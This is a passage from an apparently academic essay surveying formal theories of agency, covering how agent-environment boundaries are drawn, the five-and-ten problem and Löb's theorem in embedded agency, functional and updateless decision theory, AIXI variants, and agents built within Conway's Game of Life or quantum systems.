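The same symmetry appears when we know exactly how both halves of a system work. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, model an agent and its environment as two coupled machines. At each step, the agent's state x determines an action r(x). The environment responds by moving from its state y to a new state y′ and producing a sensor value s. The agent then moves to a new state u(x, s). The two machines have slightly different forms, but Virgo and colleagues call this a modelling choice and say they could have swapped the forms with only small changes.

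Suppose a thermostat is either on or off and the room's temperature is an even number of degrees. In each step, the room warms by 2 degrees if the thermostat is on and cools by 2 degrees if it is off. The thermostat then switches on if the new temperature is below 21 degrees and off if it is above.

Virgo and colleagues add a *good set*, the combinations of states that ought to occur. Here it might contain every combination with a temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. They call the agent a good regulator if the good set contains a *regulating set*, a non-empty set of combinations that the system never leaves once it is inside. The thermostat has at least two:

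| | Temperatures that go with "on" | Temperatures that go with "off" |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller regulating set | 20 | 22 |
| Largest regulating set | 20 or 22 | 22 or 24 |

They prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensor, though the beliefs may be trivial. Here, an observer could interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is one of those listed beside it. Her choice of regulating set then determines what the thermostat "believes", either that the room is at exactly 20 degrees or that it is at one of 20 and 22.

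The observer could also treat the room as the agent. The same regulating sets show that the room and the thermostat stay within the good set, and using the smaller set, she could interpret 20 degrees as the room's "belief" that the thermostat is on. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regulation is symmetric, and that the observer breaks the symmetry when she decides which machine has the goal. They write that the goals and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. They deny that her choice is arbitrary, because the system must behave in a way that fits the interpretation, but the thermostat and the room both meet that condition.

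Watching how well each machine copes would not settle the matter. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives conditions for interpreting a machine as solving a decision problem whose state it cannot fully observe. These conditions depend only on the machine. Its actions must be optimal according to the beliefs we attribute to it, even if they work poorly in its actual surroundings. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent.

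Abel and colleagues use "frame of reference" to mean all the choices on which they think agency depends, including where to draw the boundary. The frame breaks the symmetry between the two sides of the boundary by stipulating which one is the agent. In an example they borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, which may belong to her or to her surroundings depending on what she is doing. Moving the boundary can change which policy is best for the agent.

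*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the self extends roughly as far as reliable control, so it can come to include other people who coordinate with it. This would put a firmly held stick inside the boundary. But we have to identify the agent before we can ask what it controls.

### Where an action starts

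Other researchers have recently looked for the asymmetry in the system itself. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue that treating a system as an agent may predict its behaviour but does not identify the mechanism that starts its actions. If we trace an arm movement back to the motor neurons, the motor cortex and whatever came before, no point stands out as the beginning. They propose that an action begins when a higher level of the system affects a lower one.

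Philosophers have long doubted that this can happen, because higher-level properties *supervene* on lower-level ones, meaning they cannot change unless something at the lower level changes too. For example, the average activity of a group of neurons cannot change unless the activity of at least one neuron changes. The average therefore seems to have no influence beyond that of the neurons.

Ohmura and colleagues accept this for any single higher-level property. But they argue that a system with several such properties can also have a sequence that determines how to combine them, and that this sequence does not supervene on the lower level. For example, a brain might have three such averages and always use feedback to make two of them equal. A sequence of labels, which can follow its own laws, specifies which two. When the label changes, the feedback adjusts the neurons until the new pair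 is equal.

In this proposal, the two levels are unequal because the higher level sets targets that the lower level meets. The proposal also gives a reason to say that the sleeper whose arm knocks the needle has not acted, since Ohmura and colleagues hold that the system can restrict this feedback during sleep.

However, something physical presumably has to store the sequence. If we count that store as part of the lower level, the sequence seems to supervene on it after all. If we leave it out, we have drawn another boundary, inside the brain, and the sequence looks like an input from outside. Ohmura and colleagues take the outer boundary, between the system and its environment, as a prerequisite, so we could not use their account to decide whether to look for the two levels in the thermostat or in the room.

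### Systems that rebuild themselves

An organism keeps remaking itself, which its surroundings usually do not do. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) bases its theory of agency on this fact. The processes in a cell depend on constraints, such as the enzymes that channel its reactions. These constraints decay, and the cell's own processes replace them. López-Díaz and Gershenson call this *organisational closure*, although the cell still takes in matter and energy from outside. Because the constraints decay and recover at different speeds, the theory has to describe the cell over time instead of at a single moment.

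With closure, a system can also have goals without an observer assigning them. A part of a cell has a function because it helps maintain the organisation it depends on, whereas a thermostat has a function because a user or designer gave it one. López-Díaz and Gershenson criticise theories in which any system counts as an agent if an observer can identify a preferred state for it, since flames and hurricanes also keep themselves going for a while. They treat Markov blankets as modelling tools that we may apply once we understand the organisation.

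They do not consider closure sufficient for agency, and separate four conditions that other authors often merge:

- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates its own constraints.
- **Goal-directedness:** it maintains what it needs to stay viable.
- **Agency:** it adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures.
- **Open-endedness:** it can change the terms on which it will be viable in future, including its own norms.

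This proposal breaks the symmetry between agent and environment better than the others. A cell rebuilds its membrane, while the pond around it does not depend on the cell to rebuild its banks. Neither a thermostat nor the room it is in rebuilds itself, so neither counts as an agent, which seems right.

The boundary still depends partly on our choices. A beaver repairs both its body and its dam, and depends on both. Closure might count the dam as part of the beaver, or it might pick out an agent made of the beaver and the dam. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that which parts play which causal roles can change with the scale and with what we want to explain, and that we need interventions to find out whether a real system has the organisation in the diagram. Their theory therefore also needs an outside experimenter.

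### What a model of the whole leaves out

We could also model the agent and the environment as one process, with no boundary between them. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) compare this with modelling each separately. A model of the environment predicts observations from actions, a model of the agent predicts actions from observations, and a joint model predicts both and has no inputs. They build the smallest adequate model of each kind by treating all histories that lead to the same predictions as one state.

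In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, the environment is a hidden bit. One action resets it by a fair coin toss, and the other leaves it alone. After each action, the agent receives a reading of the bit that is sometimes wrong. Suppose it is wrong 20% of the time (they do not fix a figure). After a reset and a reading of 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 80%. If the agent leaves the bit alone and keeps reading 1, the probability rises to 94%, then 98%, and continues to rise with every further reading. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions therefore needs infinitely many states.

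Now suppose that the agent always resets the bit after leaving it alone once or twice. Long runs of readings never occur, so a joint model needs only finitely many states. Baltieri and colleagues prove that a joint model determines a restricted model of the environment, which covers only the sequences of actions the agent actually produces. It does not in general determine the full model, and here it does not specify what the readings would be if the agent left the bit alone ten times in a row. This makes precise Pearl's remark that interventions disappear from a model of everything.

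The joint model treats the agent and the environment equally, but it assumes a boundary between them. Baltieri and colleagues begin with two sets of symbols, one for actions and one for observations. Only these labels break the symmetry between the two sides. If we exchanged them, the model of the environment would become the model of the agent, apart from a convention about timing. Their comparison shows what we can learn from each side of a boundary.

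### Who picks the frame?

If agency depends on a frame, someone apparently has to choose the frame, and choosing seems to be something an agent does. Ohmura and colleagues mention a possible regress here. If an outside agent is needed to distinguish a system from its surroundings, another is needed to distinguish that agent from its own surroundings.

Defining control relative to a frame does not by itself start this regress. A train can move at 100 kilometres an hour relative to a platform even if nobody is standing there. Similarly, given the four worlds with rain and umbrellas, it is a mathematical fact that the person controls the umbrella in one frame and the weather controls the rain in another, whether or not anyone picks either frame.

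But then there are far too many agents. To say that the person is an agent and the weather is not, we need a reason to prefer some frames to others. Organisational closure is one reason that doesn't depend on an observer's interests, though it applies most clearly to living things. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power. A frame that helps with prediction helps somebody who has limited information, so this standard involves an observer. The observer need not be an agent, because a program that never acted on anything could carry out Orseau and colleagues' calculation, which compares explanations of a record of behaviour.

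The agent might also draw the boundary itself. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* suggests that an animal learning what its movements do has to separate the changes it makes from those that would have happened anyway. No second agent is then needed to draw the boundary. But this explains how an agent could find its own boundary, and we would already have to know which system was looking for it.

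An observer who only predicts faces a further problem, because a frame contains more than what happens. Each day, the person with the umbrella chooses one option and meets one kind of weather, so a complete record of her life would give only one entry of the table per day. The definitions of control and observation use the whole table, including what would have happened on a rainy day if she had left the umbrella at home.

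## How an agent inside the model can reason about acting otherwise

Someone outside the model can fill in the whole umbrella table by trying each option in turn. This is harder for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. If the agent's model of the world contains its own program and all the program's inputs, the model already implies what the agent will do, so assuming that it does something else contradicts the model.

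Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe this problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, so he can compare the results of different presses. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change. Her choice is a fact about that world, and she has no function that would take a different choice as input. If she is certain that she won't do A, conditional probability doesn't help her, because P(A) = 0 and the probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A) = 0/0, which is undefined.

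### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The world program outputs 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one in the time allowed, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten.

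This looks safe, because taking the five never pays more. But in logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". The agent goes wrong as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The world pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
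3. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of S is true too, whatever amount it mentions.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this much from the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Step 5 is surprising because step 4 concerns only what would follow *if* there were a proof. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. The usual derivation uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then S is true". If L were provable, the system could prove that L is provable and derive S. S would then be provable, and by step 4 it would be true. The system has therefore proved that if L is provable, then S is true, which amounts to proving L. It can then prove that L is provable, and S follows.

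The agent has made no logical error. S is true because the agent takes the five. More thinking does not help, since an agent that stopped searching early would have missed the proof and taken the ten. People don't seem to get stuck this way. Someone who knows she will take the ten may believe she would have to be blind to take the five, but this absurd belief is harmless because it counts against the worse option.

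Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the ten the default. The agent could instead look for any proofs about what its options pay, shortest first, and take the better option. It would then take the ten, because the non-spurious proofs are very short. But if we make the world's program more complicated without changing what it pays, those proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly do. The agent may then find a spurious proof first.

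### Acting against the proof

In one repair, the agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some option, and if it finds one, it takes that option at once. If its proof system proves only true sentences, the agent will never find such a proof, because taking the option would make the proof's conclusion false.

Suppose the agent then found a proof that taking the ten pays 0. The world's program also provides a short proof that taking the ten pays 10. Together, the two proofs imply that the agent does not take the ten. That would already have triggered the new rule, as long as its search covers proofs long enough to combine the two. So there is no such spurious proof to find, and the agent takes the ten.

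This argument works only if there is a short proof of each option's actual utility. If the world is too complicated for the agent to prove this, the argument no longer rules out spurious proofs. The rule also commits the agent to taking any option it proves it won't take, however terrible. This is harmless only if the agent's proof system never proves a false statement.

The repair comes close to defining "acting otherwise" from inside the model, because the agent never replaces an equation. It only keeps itself from ruling out an option, then uses the ordinary "if" of logic to reason about what follows from taking it. But the definition still presupposes the agent, because somebody has written the world as a program with a place for the agent's output. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if we can try out different agents in a problem, we have already divided the universe into an agent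 and a world with a hole in it, "which is most of the work".

A related approach gives every option some probability, because an agent that knows its own program may still be unsure about its hardware. This avoids dividing by zero but does not make the agent's expectations sensible. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because it would have to be malfunctioning to do so.

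An agent would learn what usually follows each option if it were made to try each one occasionally, at moments it could not predict. This is a small randomised trial in which a random device inside the agent determines when each option is tried. But an act can have different results as a one-off than as a policy, much as post-policy and pre-policy interventions can differ in a causal game. Suppose an interviewer for a security guard job can read the applicant's source code. The applicant might get away with a single random theft, but the interviewer would not hire her if stealing were her policy.

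### Setting the output of a procedure

The interviewer responds to the applicant's program, not to anything she does on a particular day. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, is designed for situations like this. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, an agent following the theory chooses the action that would have the best outcome if its decision-making function, and therefore every copy of that function, produced that action.

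Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $4 and the other gets nothing. If we set one copy's action and hold the other's fixed, defecting always pays a dollar more. If we instead set the output of the program they share, both copies act the same way, so each gets $3 for cooperating or $1 for defecting. Functional decision theory uses the second method, so it recommends cooperating. For a similar reason, it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

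Spohn also treated a decision as the common cause of an action and a prediction, but his decision variable represents a state of mind, which could have been different. A program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact and could not have been different. If the program in fact defects, an agent that considers cooperating has to suppose a false mathematical statement is true. Meulemans and colleagues call such suppositions the theory's most problematic element, because nobody has yet given them a proper mathematical definition.

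If 7 + 5 were 13, it is unclear what else would be different. 7 + 6 might be 14, or only that one sum might change. Ordinary logic can't settle the question because a contradiction implies everything, which is how the agent came to take the five. Pearl's surgery avoids contradictions by deleting one equation and keeping the rest, but it requires a graph of what depends on what, and there is no agreed graph of this kind for mathematical facts.

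This matters when the other player is not an exact copy. Its program might compute the same function by a different method, or contain one extra line. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent's control over similar programs should drop sharply as the programs become less alike, but ask how this would work. Functional decision theory gives a reason to intervene on the procedure instead of the act, but it takes the intervention for granted.

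The closely related updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, evaluates an agent's whole pattern of responses, including those to things it has not observed. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it and 25 cents by hiding it, since hiding it leaves Bob's probability at 50%.

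But if Alice always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and every high card will cost her a dollar. Showing low cards costs her 50 cents on average, while hiding every card costs 25 cents. Under updateless decision theory, she should hide even a low card, as she would have committed to doing before the draw. This requires her earlier self to have foreseen every possible situation, which an agent much smaller than its world may be unable to do. It also requires her to compare policies she will not adopt, which again raises the question of how to suppose a different output.

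### An ideal learner that cannot include itself

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical ideal learner. It considers every environment that a program could generate and gives each program an initial weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so a program 10 bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI discards programs that conflict with its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

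AIXI can consider other actions because each program takes AIXI's actions as inputs. It can compare the results of different inputs, as Alexei does with his video game. But this setup assumes the intervention from the start and leaves AIXI outside every environment it considers.

AIXI also cannot represent a world that contains another AIXI. Its list includes only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI's own choices are too hard to compute in this way. In such a world, AIXI gives the true environment zero probability, so its beliefs lack what game theorists call a "grain of truth", and its predictions may not converge to the truth.

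A natural remedy is to treat actions and observations as a single sequence and predict both. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent "joint AIXI". Its actions now count as evidence, because hypotheses that predicted them gain weight.

They examine a simple environment in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct next reward does not converge to 1. Ordinary AIXI learns this environment whatever actions it takes.

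The failure depends on the fact that joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol may add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If it gives 0.3 to a reward of 1 and 0.1 to a reward of 0, for example, we can rescale these to 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this rescaling, joint AIXI's predictions eventually become correct in any deterministic environment on its list, however the actions are chosen. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments involving chance, but this is an open question.

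The negative result is limited, because no program can generate the troublesome sequence of actions and joint AIXI might never produce it either. Nobody knows, then, whether joint AIXI would behave well in practice. Its model also includes only part of the agent. Joint AIXI predicts its own actions, but none of its hypotheses can reproduce the planner that compares them.

*Reflective AIXI* avoids this mismatch with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A program might query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. With such an oracle, an environment can contain other agents of the same kind.

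Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because a program can produce successive guesses that converge to the answers of a suitable oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which they wrote with Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, applies the idea to games and describes a class of strategies with a grain of truth in any computable game. Some of these strategies come close to a Nash equilibrium even when the players do not know which game they are playing.

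Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power. It can represent other agents like itself without treating its own choice as part of the environment, so its actions remain inputs from outside. In the most extreme model Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed in 2012, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. This puts the agent fully inside the universe, but Demski and Garrabrant object that the model defines intelligence in terms of a designer who thinks about the world from outside and selects an agent to place in it.

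### Conditioning on one's own action

Meulemans and colleagues combine prediction of the agent's own actions with a grain of truth. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each describing both the agent's actions and how everything else responds. The agent assesses an action by what it should expect given that it takes that action, as evidential decision theory recommends.

Suppose the agent in the prisoner's dilemma above thinks it equally likely that both copies cooperate and that both defect. If it learned that it cooperates, it would conclude that the other copy does too. Setting its action from outside would instead leave the other copy's chance of cooperating at one half.

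| Action | Expected payoff given that the agent takes it | Expected payoff if somebody sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| Defect | $1.00 | $2.50 |

Meulemans and colleagues argue that an embedded agent should use the middle column, because its deliberation is part of how the universe unfolds, not an interference from outside. The agent acts as if its choice decided which universe it lives in. Because the agent is uncertain which program it is running, it never has to suppose that a mathematical fact is false.

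To avoid dividing by zero, the agent must give every possible history a nonzero probability. It can do this by including one hypothesis in which everything happens at random. But its expectations may still be as bad as those of the agent that took the five. Suppose it gives 99.9% probability to universes in which it takes the five and gets 5, and nearly all the rest to universes in which it takes the ten and gets nothing. Given that it takes the ten, it expects almost nothing, so it takes the five and never discovers its mistake.

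Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs that make this policy the agent's best response. They also prove that if the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent in it, its predictions converge to the truth. They construct hypotheses that meet this condition, using either reflective oracles or a similar device of their own. But they prove convergence only for the history that actually happens, so the agent may still have false beliefs about actions it never takes.

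I don't think this theory eliminates interventions entirely. To find its best policy, the agent replaces its predictions about its own actions with a candidate policy and keeps its predictions of what follows each action. This closely resembles Pearl's surgery, although the predictions the agent keeps reflect evidence as well as causal effects. The theory also takes as given which symbols are actions and which are observations, and it leaves out the possibility of the environment changing the agent's program.

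### An agent made of cells

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, instead start with the rules of a world and build the agent out of them. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The game can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of cells can run an agent's program. To predict a cell's colour two steps ahead, we need to know the colours of the 24 cells around it, and this boundary grows as we look further ahead.

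Lewandowski and colleagues describe an agent as three sets of cells, for its inputs, its outputs and its internal state. They prove that if the input cells coincide with the boundary of the internal state over some number of steps, the agent has a policy, and everything else is an environment that it partly observes. The usual model of an agent interacting with an environment then follows from the rules of the world. But someone still has to choose the cells, and every finite patch of the grid has a boundary in this sense.

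In a world like this, we can work out what would have happened if the output cells had been different by recolouring them and applying the rules, which work for any arrangement of cells. But the agent's inputs and internal state already determine its outputs, so the recolouring has to come from outside. The agent also can't rerun the whole world with different outputs, because a world always has more capacity than an agent inside it. So this account locates the agent's actions within the world, but their alternatives still depend on an intervention.

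### Comparing alternatives in copies

An agent that cannot rerun the world may still be able to rerun a small model of it. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, ask what this requires physically. On their account, an agent builds a model of its surroundings and copies it once for each available action, such as walking to campus or taking the bus. It then works out what would happen in each copy and performs the action with the best result.

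No physical process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, even though ordinary computers copy data easily. A device that correctly copies two states, 0 and 1, will turn a superposition of them into an entangled pair instead of two separate copies. Approximate copying is possible, but the copies get worse as their number increases. On a scale where a perfect copy scores 1 and a random state averages 1/2, the best method scores 5/6 for two copies and approaches 2/3 for many. A purely quantum agent's models would therefore get worse as it considered more options.

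No quantum operation can reliably select and perform the better of two actions for every possible state, even with an unlimited supply of identical states. In one of Adlam and colleagues' examples, the agent wants a system to be in state 0 and can either leave it alone or flip it. Leaving it alone would give a 75% chance of finding it in state 0. The circuit that "deliberates" gives only 62.5%, because it performs a mixture of the two actions.

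These problems disappear if the agent knows that every state it encounters belongs to a fixed set of perfectly distinguishable states. Interaction with their surroundings gives large objects roughly this property, which is why people and ordinary computers can compare alternatives. Adlam and colleagues conclude that agents need such classical resources, at least if agency means this kind of deliberation.

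Copying gives "acting otherwise" a modest physical meaning, because the agent can simulate an alternative without anything different happening in the outside world. But Adlam and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed list of actions and knows what each one does to a given state. The copies must also leave out the program that is making the comparison, because a copy that contained it would make whatever choice that program makes. To see what another choice would lead to, the agent would then have to overwrite the choice in the copy, acting on its own model as an outside experimenter.
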